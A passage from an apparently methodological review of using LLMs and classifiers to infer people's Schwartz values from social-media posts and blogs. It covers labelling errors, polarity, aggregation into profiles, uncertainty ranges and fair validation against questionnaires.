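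But the notes could also mislead the classifier. In one sentence, a commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals must be handled better. The human label was conformity to rules, and the classifier got it right without notes. When given a note about the security of society, it wrongly added that value too, apparently because migration is often associated with it. Posts will cause the same problem, since a person can write about the police, church or money without caring about security, tradition or power.

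Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, set an easier task. They gave 20 LLMs 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and asked them to name the most prominent value in each text. On average, the models chose the expected value 68% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, chose the expected value 86% of the time.

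| Study | Texts | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Arguments on public questions | Find all of 20 values | F1 0.69 |
| Yeste and Rosso, first paper | Single sentences from news and manifestos | Find all of 19 values | F1 0.33 |
| Yeste and Rosso, second paper | The same kind of sentence, some with the full article | Find all of 19 values | F1 0.31 (classifier), 0.24 (LLM) |
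| Milkova and Rudnev | Posts on VKontakte | Find all of ten values | F1 0.53 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Selected Russian texts | Name the main one of ten values | 86% correct (best model), 68% (average) |

The high scores in the last row partly reflect how Chetvergov and colleagues chose the test texts. Two other models had labelled more than 43,000 candidates, and the test texts came from the third on which they agreed. A real timeline also contains texts like those on which the models disagreed.

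### Values that LLMs confuse

The errors that Chetvergov and colleagues found were far from random. About half were between neighbours on the circle of values, twice as many as chance would produce. Several also went mainly one way:

| Expected value | Label the models often gave | How often | The reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
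| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

In the texts that misled them most often, the models classified concern for everyone as kindness to particular people, following a rule as valuing the safety that the rule brings, and keeping an inherited custom as obedience.

Random errors tend to cancel out over many posts, but errors in one direction do not. A person who often writes about equal access to medicine would be scored too low on universalism and too high on benevolence, and more posts on the subject would not correct this. Someone who writes about her children would not be affected. The confusion therefore distorts comparisons between people as well as the averages. Across the study, it made openness to change look 4.9 percentage points more common than it was and conservation 3 points less common.

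Milkova and Rudnev found a similar tendency in GPT-4. Among posts that most of their experts labelled as conservation, GPT-4 labelled about 10% as openness to change, and it did the same with about 10% of the self-transcendence posts. One of the posts reads "I really, really, really want to be healthy". The experts read such posts as expressing a wish for security, while GPT-4 seemed to read them as being about self-improvement. It also treated posts about exhaustion, whose writers were just trying to hold on, as signs of personal growth.

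Both studies used Russian texts, and the tilt may differ in other languages. It also differs between models. In Chetvergov and colleagues' test, one coding model labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma 4 made most of these errors much less often. Models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than unrelated ones. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a correction worked out for one model will work for its successor, and if they change models halfway through a study, they may mistake the effect of the switch for a change in people's values.

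### Mentioning a value and endorsing it

EAVIT would probably label the invented post with security, which would be correct under its own rules. It trains its small model with a prompt to identify the values most prominently "reflected or opposed" in the text, and the final label records only that a value is relevant. Someone who checks the locks twice every night and someone who leaves home with nowhere to sleep could both get the security label.

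In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers for relevance and polarity. The relevance classifier estimates how likely a post is to express each of the ten values. If a value's relevance is above 0.5, the polarity classifier scores the post's attitude towards it from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Otherwise the polarity is left blank, so that a post isn't treated as neutral towards a value it probably doesn't express.

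They applied both classifiers to more than 11,000 Reddit discussion groups. r/AskAPriest and r/atheism were both among the groups where tradition was most prominent, and counting mentions would not distinguish them. Conformity was prominent in groups about police brutality and bad neighbours, and the attitude towards it was very negative in r/Vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy.

Polarity is difficult even for people to judge. Two annotators labeled 200 Reddit posts and comments with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and settled on a label for each text. The polarity classifier had an F1 of 0.72 against those labels.

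LLMs can do the same job in two steps. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to detect the values in a text and GPT-4.1 to mark each one as endorsed, discouraged or discussed neutrally. On 240 examples, the combined result agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62. Two people who did only the detection step agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75.

The definition of polarity also matters. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* instructs annotators of Reddit text to choose "negative" if a sentence expresses the value negatively or describes a situation where someone breaks or disregards it. If a man complains that young people no longer give up their bus seats to the elderly, the label would be negative because the situation violates conformity, yet he is upset because conformity matters to him. Complaints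 are common on social media, so a profile built on this definition could show some people as opposing the values that matter most to them.

The labels in Yeste and Rosso's data also don't show whether the writer favours a value, which is the question to ask when profiling a person. The original annotators recorded whether each value was "attained" or "constrained", which describes the situation in the text, not the writer's view of it. Yeste and Rosso merged these two labels because they were only asking whether the value was present.

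Researchers could also prompt the LLM to identify who holds each value. None of these sets of labels records that, and Chetvergov and colleagues list it among their future work. For the invented post, an LLM could label security as the mother's concern, label the writer as rejecting it, and quote the word "anyway" as evidence. The quoted evidence would let a person check a sample of the labels quickly.

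### How much readers disagree

Each label so far has been measured against an agreed answer. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues doubt that such an answer always exists. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and chose a sample with enough examples of the rarer values. After completing training and passing a short test, 1,079 American raters each scored 30 of these posts from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values, which produced 32,370 sets of ratings.

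One post said that not every disability is visible. The raters agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition. But some took it as a reminder to be humble about what we can tell from someone's appearance, while others saw little or no humility in it.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement between two labellers by comparing the order in which each ranked the nineteen values for the same post. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical.

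| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These correlations understate the agreement. Most values get a 0 on most posts, so small differences can reorder the whole list. If two people each see a single value in a post and choose neighbouring values, their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out. On the 0–6 scale, a typical rater was 1.1 points from the average of the others, and the trained GPT-4o was 0.8 points from it.

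*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested another LLM labeller on 4,503 of the same posts. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, the labeller's typical error against the average rating was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for a single annotator. This comparison favours the LLM, because cautious ratings in the middle of the scale are rarely far from an average. Still, an LLM may already predict how a group of readers would rate a post better than any one of them could.

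Part of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. In the invented post, for example, a cautious reader might focus on the mountain road and a restless one on Monday's departure.

Epstein and colleagues used these differences to improve their predictions. In a pilot study with 51 people, they identified the combinations of post and value that readers disagreed about most and turned 25 of them into a questionnaire. A new rater answers it once, and a statistical model combines the answers with the trained GPT-4o's ratings to predict how that rater will rate other posts. This raised the correlation from 0.294 to 0.334, with the largest adjustments for humility and the two forms of benevolence.

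### What counts as a correct label

The personalised model would be useful to a social network for showing people more of the posts they would find caring or tolerant, because that depends on predicting the reader's impression. But it could distort a profile of the writer. If a security-minded reader sees more security in everyone's posts, a model adjusted to that reader would put some of the reader's values into the writer's profile. A researcher profiling writers should instead try to cancel out the reader's influence, for example by averaging labels from readers with different values.

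A reader's impression is still some evidence about the writer. People write to be understood, so when nearly every reader sees concern for others in a post, the writer probably meant to express it. The evidence is weaker when readers disagree, or when they don't know the writer and so can't tell whether "best day of my life" is sincere. None of the studies in this section asked the writers what they meant, so high agreement among readers shows only that they share an interpretation.

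Milkova and Rudnev compare their labels with those of experts, but treat the experts as an uncertain benchmark. Three experts first judged posts for one value at a time, with 200 posts per value. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.30 and was only 0.09 for conformity. Three other experts then labelled 1,000 posts for all ten values together and agreed much better, at 0.60 overall. The experts and posts were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a value such as conformity is harder to judge without considering the other values.

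They handled the LLM's uncertainty in a similar way. GPT-4 judged every post five times for each value, as EAVIT's small model does, but Milkova and Rudnev kept part of the variation instead of forcing a yes or no. A value found in four or five runs counted as 1, one found in three runs as 0.6, and anything less as 0. They chose these cut-offs by checking GPT-4 against the experts:

| Runs required | Precision | Recall | F1 |
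|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| All 5 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Even when all five of GPT-4's runs found a value, the experts disagreed about four times in ten. GPT-4 was much more consistent with itself than the experts were with one another, which shows that its labels were reliable but not that they were valid. Disagreement among its runs was still informative, because the more experts saw a value in a post, the more runs tended to find it. Milkova and Rudnev then used the graded labels to train a smaller model, which reproduced GPT-4's labels quite well, with an F1 of 0.71. Against the experts' labels it scored 0.53, the same as GPT-4, so reporting only the first score would make the model look considerably better than it is.

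The researchers regard GPT-4's labels as a coherent alternative interpretation of the posts. This is reasonable for a study of which values circulate on a network, but too lenient for a profile of one person. The person who wants to be healthy may be anxious about illness or eager to improve, and a profile that picks the wrong motive is inaccurate.

Results also differ widely between values, which the averages don't show. In the second round, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority with an F1 of 0.75 for benevolence but only 0.37 for conformity, the value on which the experts agreed least. Merging the ten values into the four higher-order groups raised the overall F1 from 0.53 to 0.64. It would therefore help if anyone labelling posts published agreement for each value separately and used the broader groups where neither people nor models can distinguish the narrower values.

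## Combining posts into a profile of one person

Researchers turn a person's posts into a profile in two main ways. They either label each post separately and combine the labels with a formula, or give an LLM everything the person wrote and have it fill in a value questionnaire as the writer would.

If a profile built by combining post labels shows that someone opposes tradition, anyone can look up the posts behind the score, correct a wrong label and recalculate. But the labeller usually processes each post separately, so it can miss a running joke or a change of mind, and errors that mostly go in one direction accumulate as more posts are added. The formula for combining labels also requires an assumption about how posts reflect a value's importance to the person.

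An LLM that reads all of a person's posts together can connect a complaint in March with a resignation in June. When it fills in a questionnaire as that person, it uses the questionnaire's own scale, so researchers can compare its answers with the person's own, item by item. It is much harder to find out whether an answer came from the content of the posts, the writer's apparent age and job, or the model's assumptions about a typical person.

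### A worked example

Suppose a writer named Clara endorses benevolence in 30 posts and opposes it in 2. She endorses tradition in 3 posts and opposes it in 9, and she never mentions security.

| Value | For | Against | Share of all mentions | Net score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 30 | 2 | 73% | 0.875 | 0.73 |
| Tradition | 3 | 9 | 27% | −0.5 | −0.13 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0% | Unknown | Unknown |

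If a researcher only counts mentions, tradition looks like Clara's second most important value, although three quarters of her posts about it are hostile. The net score takes account of polarity:

net score = (for − against) / (for + against)

The score runs from −1, when every post opposes the value, to 1, when every post endorses it. For benevolence it is 28/32, or 0.875, and for tradition it is −6/12, or −0.5. For security it is undefined, because the calculation gives 0/0.

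A net score based on few posts can be extreme by luck. Someone with a single post against tradition gets −1, the same as someone with fifty. A common remedy is to pull each score towards the population mean, and to pull harder when there are fewer posts. If n is the number of posts about the value, the person's own score gets a weight of n/(n+20) and the population mean gets the rest. With population means of 0.5 for benevolence and 0.1 for tradition, Clara's adjusted scores are:

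- Benevolence: (32/52) × 0.875 + (20/52) × 0.5 = 0.73
- Tradition: (12/32) × (−0.5) + (20/32) × 0.1 = −0.13

The number 20 is how many posts it takes for a person's own score to count as much as the population mean. It is only an example, and researchers should estimate it from their own data, as explained below. They should calculate the means from other people's posts on the same platform, using the same labeller, because the platform and the labeller both affect how often posts are labelled favourable.

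For security, n is zero, so the formula returns the population mean. That may be a sensible guess if a calculation needs a number, but it contains no information about Clara, so her profile should leave security blank.

### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Ye and colleagues call their method of scoring blogs statement by statement Generative Psychometrics for Values. It has five steps:

1. A program cuts a person's text into segments of about 250 tokens.
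2. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each segment into statements about the writer's outlook.
3. ValueLlama, an 8-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained for the purpose, estimates how likely each statement is to be relevant to a value. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the statement doesn't count for that value.
4. For relevant statements, ValueLlama estimates the probability that the statement supports the value and the probability that it opposes it. The score is the difference, so 0.90 for support and 0.05 for opposition gives 0.85. Statements that it considers neutral don't count either.
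5. The person's score on a value is the average over the statements that count.

A value with no relevant statements stays "unmeasured", which is the right treatment.

Ye and colleagues checked the steps separately. Four postgraduates trained in psychology reviewed 88 statements from 20 blog segments and accepted about 90% of them as value-laden and accurate descriptions of the writer. ValueLlama was right about relevance 90% of the time and about direction 91.5% of the time, but the 200 test items came from psychological questionnaires and were much tidier than statements from a blog.

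The statements can also add a motive that the original text doesn't state. In one example, a child finds some money and hands it to a police officer. The resulting statement is "Acting generously by giving found money to a police officer", which counts towards benevolence. But the model added the word "generously". The child may have handed the money in because that is the rule, which would be closer to conformity. Anyone checking the labels therefore needs to see the original text beside each statement.

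Ye and colleagues drew the 791 blogs in their test from a collection of 9,660. They kept blogs of more than 1,000 words and dropped those with web links or various symbols. Those symbols included ":)", so the filter may have removed some of the more cheerful writers. They report that 86.6% of 48,888 statement scores had the same direction as the writer's average for that value, which they call stability.

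The figure sounds better than it is. The writer's average includes the statement it is compared with, so a writer with only one statement about a value agrees with themselves automatically. Most values also have a usual direction that nearly all bloggers share. The counts that Ye and colleagues publish for each value make it possible to work out how well a much cruder method would do:

| Value | Scored statements per blog | Share that support the value |
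|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 12.9 | 90% |
| Achievement | 9.7 | 90% |
| Conformity | 6.5 | 27% |
| Tradition | 4.5 | 65% |
| Power | 2.6 | 83% |
| Benevolence | 1.9 | 88% |

Guessing that every statement about conformity opposes it, and that every statement about the other nine values is in favour, would be right 84.5% of the time. Knowing the individual writer's average adds only about two percentage points. A much larger gain would be surprising, since each blog has about two statements on benevolence.

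Ye and colleagues also mapped how similar the ten values were in the bloggers' scores. Related values mostly landed near each other, as Schwartz's circle predicts, but conservation was far from everything else. This may be partly because their similarity measure doesn't first subtract each value's average. Without that step, conformity, which most statements oppose, would look unlike the popular values whatever individual bloggers thought. In another test, men and women scored higher on the values that earlier surveys associate with each group. This is encouraging, but the differences can be small (both groups averaged about −0.42 on conformity). Differences between group averages are also weak evidence that any one blogger's profile is accurate, and none of the bloggers completed a questionnaire that could be used to check.

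### The profiles of 19,000 Reddit users

The largest set of profiles comes from *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether people who disagree online tend to have different values. The researchers downloaded up to 1,000 recent posts from each user who had discussed Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter or American party politics. After removing entertainment forums, very small forums and text in other languages, they had 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users.

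A trained classifier then estimated which of the ten values each comment related to. Its training data originally distinguished support for a value from opposition to it, but van der Meer and colleagues merged the two. For each user, they divided the number of mentions of each value by the total number of value mentions. This gives shares like those in Clara's table, with the same problem that hostile posts count toward the values they attack. The researchers say they assume that a value's relative frequency indicates the user's preference for it.

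Another drawback of shares is that they always add up to 100%. If Clara started posting in a forum about burglar alarms, her share for security would rise and her share for benevolence would fall, even if she was just as kind as before.

Stimulation was one of the two most frequent values in all five communities. People who argue about politics on Reddit may value excitement highly, or the classifier may have treated lively language as a sign of stimulation. Van der Meer and colleagues had no hand-labelled Reddit comments to check this against.

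The researchers tested the profiles by comparing pairs of users who had agreed with pairs who had disagreed. They ran 100 tests, varying the community, the measure of similarity and the minimum number of value mentions per user. Most tests favoured no difference between the pairs. Six favoured the hypothesis that people who disagree have less similar values, five of them in the Black Lives Matter community. All six required at least 10 mentions per user, which suggests that profiles based on fewer mentions are useless for this purpose. The negative results are harder to interpret, since the profiles may be poor or people with the same values may disagree about the facts.

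Van der Meer and colleagues recruited 26 participants who completed the 21-item PVQ and said whether they agreed with 22 Reddit posts. The researchers then compared the participants' questionnaire profiles with the estimated profiles of the users who wrote the posts. Most of these tests were inconclusive. None of the profiled Reddit users answered the questionnaire, so nobody has checked any of the 19,000 profiles against the user's self-report. Van der Meer and colleagues call for data that pairs people's posts with their self-reports.

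### Frequency, direction and importance

How often someone mentions a value, whether they are for or against it, and how much it matters to them are three different things.

How often a person mentions a value depends heavily on what they write about, and may not show how much the value matters to them. A paramedic may post about safety every day because of the job. A widow who mentions her faith only twice a year may organise her whole life around it.

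Direction is more informative for values on which people disagree, as they probably do about tradition, than for values that nearly everyone approves of. If about nine in ten statements about achievement are favourable, most people's net scores will cluster near the top of the scale, and ambitious people will be hard to distinguish from those who are mildly pleased when something goes well.

*STONIC* (2026), which profiles the values in LLMs' own outputs, shows why it helps to report detection and direction separately. In one of its profiles, a single combined number would have hidden that conformity had a slightly higher detection score than benevolence (0.170 against 0.161). Benevolence came first overall because its direction was more favourable (0.89 against 0.81).

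Neither number measures how important a value is to the writer. "Helping out is nice, I suppose" and "I gave my brother a kidney" both count as one post in favour of benevolence. The scores in Generative Psychometrics for Values don't solve this, because a score near 1 means the model is certain that the text supports the value, and the writer may still care very little about it.

Better evidence comes from posts in which two values conflict and the writer chooses between them. Someone who turns down a promotion to look after a parent has put benevolence above achievement, at least on that occasion. A researcher could have an LLM record which value the writer chose in each post and count the choices for every pair of values. This would be closer to Schwartz's definition, which treats a value's importance as relative to that of other values. But such posts are probably rare, so the method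 would need a long archive of each person's writing.

### When a value never comes up

A value with no recorded mentions in a person's posts is missing data. Clara may never mention security because she feels safe, because she prefers not to discuss her worries in public, or because her posts are mostly about her choir. The labeller may also have missed posts that did mention it. When van der Meer and colleagues looked at cases that didn't fit their hypothesis, they found some users with too few value mentions, and noted that these users might have written little about values or the classifier might have overlooked what they wrote.

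Counting shares hides the problem by giving security a score of zero, the lowest possible. An LLM answering a questionnaire can make the same mistake by treating "she never talks about it" as "not like her at all". The section on comparisons with questionnaires describes a real case.

The absence of a value from someone's posts becomes somewhat informative as the number of posts grows. Milkova and Rudnev's figures imply that about 2.8% of personal posts on VKontakte express conformity. At that rate, a person with 25 posts has an even chance of never mentioning it, so its absence means nothing. With 200 posts, the chance is less than 1%, so a person who never mentions it probably does write about it less than most people. It would still be a mistake to turn how rarely they mention conformity into a low score for how important it is to them.

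Blanks also complicate centring, which subtracts a person's average across all values from each of their scores. If two people have different blanks, their averages cover different values and their centred scores aren't comparable. Researchers can compare only the values for which both people have scores, or use the four higher-order groups, which are less likely to be empty.

### Having an LLM answer as the writer

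Yun and colleagues inferred values from their participants' chats by having an LLM answer the PVQ-RR as each person, with a reason and a confidence level for each answer. Participants had sent an average of 159 messages each.

The reasons made some errors easy to spot. One man rated the importance of being wealthy 5 out of 6, and the LLM gave him 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. In another case, the LLM was 95% confident that it was very important to a woman never to be shamed. She had told the chatbot that she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist", and the LLM mistook this private feeling for a concern about public image. Her own rating was 3 out of 6, and she explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

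Some participants found the LLM's reasons too convincing, and a persuasive reason can still be wrong. The model also may not have relied on the reasons it gave. Asking it to quote the exact message behind every answer would at least let a reader check whether the message exists and is relevant to the question.

The LLM's answers were as consistent as people's, with a median alpha across the nineteen values of 0.78 for the LLM and 0.72 for the participants. This is weak evidence that the answers are accurate, because a model that forms one impression of a person and applies it to all three items for a value will be consistent even if that impression is wrong. For wealth, alpha was −0.12, so the LLM's answers to the three items were inconsistent with each other. It seems to have distinguished having money from showing it off, while participants tended to answer both in the same way.

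A more serious danger is that the model describes people in general instead of the person who wrote the posts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested for this with personality traits. GPT-4 and three much smaller open models read Facebook posts from 125 people, about 870 words per person, and answered a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They also answered it without any posts.

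The posts often made little difference. For openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.58 without posts and 0.50 with them, while two of the small models had an error of 0.47 without them. With posts, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people but 1.1 for the least open quarter. Since the typical person in the sample scored 4.25, a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce much the same pattern. As the researchers added text from the six longest archives, GPT-4's error sometimes fell, but sometimes it stayed flat or rose.

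Some of the difficulty was in filling in the questionnaire. When the researchers gave the models a person's true trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 reproduced them well for extraversion and neuroticism, but the small models mostly did not. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably use a long archive better. Any study of this kind should still include a run without posts, which takes little compute.

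Richer material than social-media posts helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which LLMs answered survey questions using long interviews with the participants. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by how well the participant reproduced their own answers two weeks later. On a general social survey, this ratio was 0.83 with the interviews and 0.74 with only demographic details such as age and sex, so much of the accuracy did not depend on anything the person had said. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested whether LLM stand-ins capture how participants differ in their answers to the same question. Detailed information about each person improved the correlation between the stand-ins' answers and the participants' answers, but it remained about as weak as the correlation between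 height and intelligence.

The adjustment in Clara's example also pulls estimates towards the average, but the researcher chooses how strongly, and anyone can undo it. An LLM pulls them by an unknown amount, and may do so even for people who have written a great deal. Letting the model decline to answer is a partial safeguard. The prompts in *Digital Twins* include an "NA" option for text that is too short or irrelevant, and a value with too many such answers should stay blank in the profile.

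None of these studies tested both methods on the same writers, so it is unclear which is more accurate. Giving an LLM all of a person's posts at once is probably better for estimating how important each value is to them, because the posts together can show what they gave up for what. I would still not rely on the scores for an individual unless they are clearly more accurate than scores the LLM produces without the posts. Combining labels from separate posts is safer where someone may need to contest the result.

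### Attaching uncertainty

Each score should come with a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small counts, gives 95% ranges for Clara's net scores of 0.60 to 0.97 for benevolence and −0.82 to 0.06 for tradition. She clearly favours benevolence, but her twelve posts about tradition don't quite rule out that she is neutral about it.

Even these ranges are too narrow if the posts are not independent. For example, eight of Clara's nine posts against tradition may come from one quarrel about her sister's wedding. A researcher can account for this by resampling whole conversations or weeks instead of single posts. To resample conversations, she draws a random set of them, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates the score. She repeats this a thousand times and uses the spread of the scores as the measure of uncertainty.

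Resampling doesn't account for labelling errors. If a labeller reverses the direction of 10% of posts, a person who endorses a value every time will score about 0.8 instead of 1, however many posts there are. The researcher can estimate such errors by hand-checking a sample of labels, and correct for them.

When an LLM answers a questionnaire, the researcher can give it different random parts of the archive and see how much the answers change. Repeating the run with the same text is a much weaker check, and in *Digital Twins* it gave almost identical results. The model's stated confidence is no substitute either, since it was 95% for an answer about one woman that turned out to be wrong.

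### Splitting the posts in half

To estimate reliability, a researcher splits each writer's posts in half and builds a profile from each half. For each value, the researcher then correlates the two sets of scores across writers. If people who score high on tradition in one half also score high in the other, the method is measuring something stable about them or their writing.

The correlation describes profiles based on half the text, and a profile based on all of it should be more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the correction, where r is the correlation between the halves:

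reliability of the whole = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.5 between the halves gives a reliability of 1/1.5, or 0.67. Reliability also gives one way to find the number 20 in Clara's adjustment. If the writers in a study have about 40 posts each on a value and the reliability is 0.67, a person's own score should get about two thirds of the weight, and 40/(40+20) is two thirds. If the halves had correlated at only 0.2, the reliability would be 0.33 and the number would be 80, so the population mean would get much more weight.

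If posts from the same argument are split between the two halves, the halves will match too closely, so it is better to keep conversations together or alternate by month. Comparing the first years with the last years is a harder test, because the person may have changed in between. The result also applies only to the kind of text in the study. In *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, Haber (2015) measured how stable inferred traits and values were in samples of different sizes from Twitter, email, blogs and forums, and concluded that models need tuning to each medium.

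Agreement between scores from the two halves of people's posts doesn't establish validity, since an LLM that gave every retired farmer the same high score on tradition would also produce that agreement. If the scores for a value barely agree, the researcher should merge that value with its neighbours on the circle of values or leave it out, because scores that don't predict each other are unlikely to predict questionnaire answers.

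## Designing a fair test against a questionnaire

Comparing a profile with the writer's answers to a value questionnaire is the most practical way to check its accuracy, though the writer's behaviour and the judgement of people who know them can also help.

In their case study, Zhu and colleagues tested EAVIT on text that GPT-4 wrote from questionnaire answers. They took real people's answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey, one for each Schwartz value, then gave each person's answers to GPT-4 and told it to play someone with those values. EAVIT labelled the text that GPT-4 wrote, and Zhu and colleagues checked the result against the original answers. This shows how well EAVIT can recover values that a model deliberately put into a text, but not how well it would do on real posts.

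### Real people, old text and hidden answers

A fair test would go like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who already have an archive, and use only what they wrote before the invitation. Someone who knows that a psychologist will read her posts may write different ones.
2. Participants complete the full 57-item PVQ-RR soon after the invitation, and not straight after talking to a chatbot.
3. The researchers divide the participants at random into a development group and a test group. They use the development group to write prompts, set thresholds and choose how to combine posts.
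4. They register the plan, including the prompts, the exact model version, the minimum number of posts for each value, the treatment of blanks and the main measure of agreement.
5. They run the method once on the test group and report the result for every value.

The model and the people who write its prompts must not see the test group's questionnaire answers. Answers can also leak in through the posts. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) describes several datasets built from people who had shared their personality type on social media. A model that finds "I'm an INFJ" in someone's timeline has copied the answer rather than inferred it, so researchers should delete posts that mention test results.

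A subtler problem is that the model may have seen the questions in training. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built LLM stand-ins for real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and the stand-ins the same further questions. The stand-ins strongly preferred default options in a famous version of an experiment but not in a new version, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. LLMs have presumably been trained on text about the PVQ too, so a stricter test would add newly written portraits that no model can have seen.

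The data has to be split into two groups by person. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records, and only 44 clearly reported using separate data for training, tuning and testing. One popular collection contains at least two essays by each student, so splitting the essays at random can put the same student in both groups. In a collection of video clips, more than 80% of the clips used for tuning and testing came from videos that also supplied training clips.

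A study that uses an LLM without training it still needs a separate test group, because choosing the prompt that agrees best with the questionnaire is itself a kind of training. If a researcher tries ten useless prompts on 100 people, and the prompts' scores are unrelated to each other, the best prompt's scores will correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.15 on average, by luck alone.

### Ordering one person's values and telling people apart

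"Agreement with the questionnaire" can mean two things. A method may put one person's values in the right order, for example by finding that David cares more about benevolence than power. Or it may tell people apart on one value, for example by finding that David cares more about tradition than Emma does. These invented scores show why doing well on the order can be misleading:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Tradition | Power | Correlation with the population means |
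|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | |
| David | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Emma | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| David minus the mean | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.4 | |
| Emma minus the mean | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | |

Emma differs from the average person in exactly the opposite way to David. Yet if a program ignored their posts and gave everyone the population means, such as 3.5 for tradition, its scores would correlate at more than 0.9 with both of theirs, even though it couldn't tell anyone apart. Any method for inferring a person's values from text has to beat this average-profile baseline.

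The baseline does well because most people rank values in a similar order. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. On average, benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism, then security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Each nation's ratings correlated at 0.92, on average, with the mean of the other nations. Individuals vary more than national averages do, so the baseline will usually fit a person less well than a country. Researchers need to calculate it for their own participants.

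Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, showed how to separate the typical part of a profile from the distinctive part. The researcher subtracts the population mean for each value from the person's questionnaire score, does the same with the scores from text, and correlates what remains. In the table, David's and Emma's full profiles correlate at 0.70, but their distinctive profiles correlate at −1. Centring is a separate step that subtracts a person's own average across all the values. A test needs both steps, with centring first.

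Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, conclude that most of the agreement between two full personality profiles probably comes from some traits having higher averages than others. They add that the typical profile is flattering, and that people describe those they like in more typical terms. An LLM that described every writer kindly would therefore seem more accurate than it was.

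Schwartz and Bardi give an example of how much comparing ratings with a norm can change their interpretation. American students rated benevolence highest, at 4.70, but this was close to the international student average of 4.59. They rated hedonism third, at 4.52, which was far above the average of 3.82, so a description of what is distinctive about these students should start with hedonism.

The population means must come from the same population as the test group. Ugandan students' value ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the international student average, and conformity ranked first in all of the black African samples. In Uganda, a method could therefore beat a worldwide baseline just by recognising that the writers are Ugandan. The development group is a better source of means than the worldwide average, provided its members also come from the test group's population.

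A method can also compare people correctly but get the order of a person's own values wrong. Suppose an LLM adds 1.5 points to everyone's tradition score. David now gets 5.4 and Emma 4.6, so the LLM still places them correctly relative to each other, but tradition has become David's most important value. This error wouldn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether traditional people vote differently, but it would matter a great deal in an app that tells David what he cares about most.

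A constant error like this is fairly easy to correct. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used part of their human data to correct the average error on each item of a personality questionnaire. This nearly eliminated the differences in average trait scores between people and their LLM stand-ins, but it hardly improved the correlations across people.

Zhang and Ma also found a large gap between the two kinds of agreement. In one set of 17 tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and results on about half of the tasks were no better than random answers. Correlations within each person's answers were medium to large. Peng and colleagues note that the much higher correlation in Park and colleagues' interview study was also calculated within each person's answers. Researchers who report a correlation should therefore state whether they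 calculated it across people or within each person's answers. Matching a group's average answers is weaker evidence still, and *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that it doesn't establish whether individual answers are right.

### How many people

The margin of error depends on how many people have a score for the value in question. If the correlation across people comes out at 0.40, the 95% ranges are:

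| People with a score on the value | Range |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.05 to 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.28 to 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

A test with 20 people is too small to show whether the method is excellent or useless. About 400 seems a sensible minimum, though a study may have to recruit many more. If only a third of participants have written enough about conformity to be scored on it, getting 400 scores requires 1,200 participants. Showing that a method beats a good baseline may take even more, because the difference between two correlations is often small.

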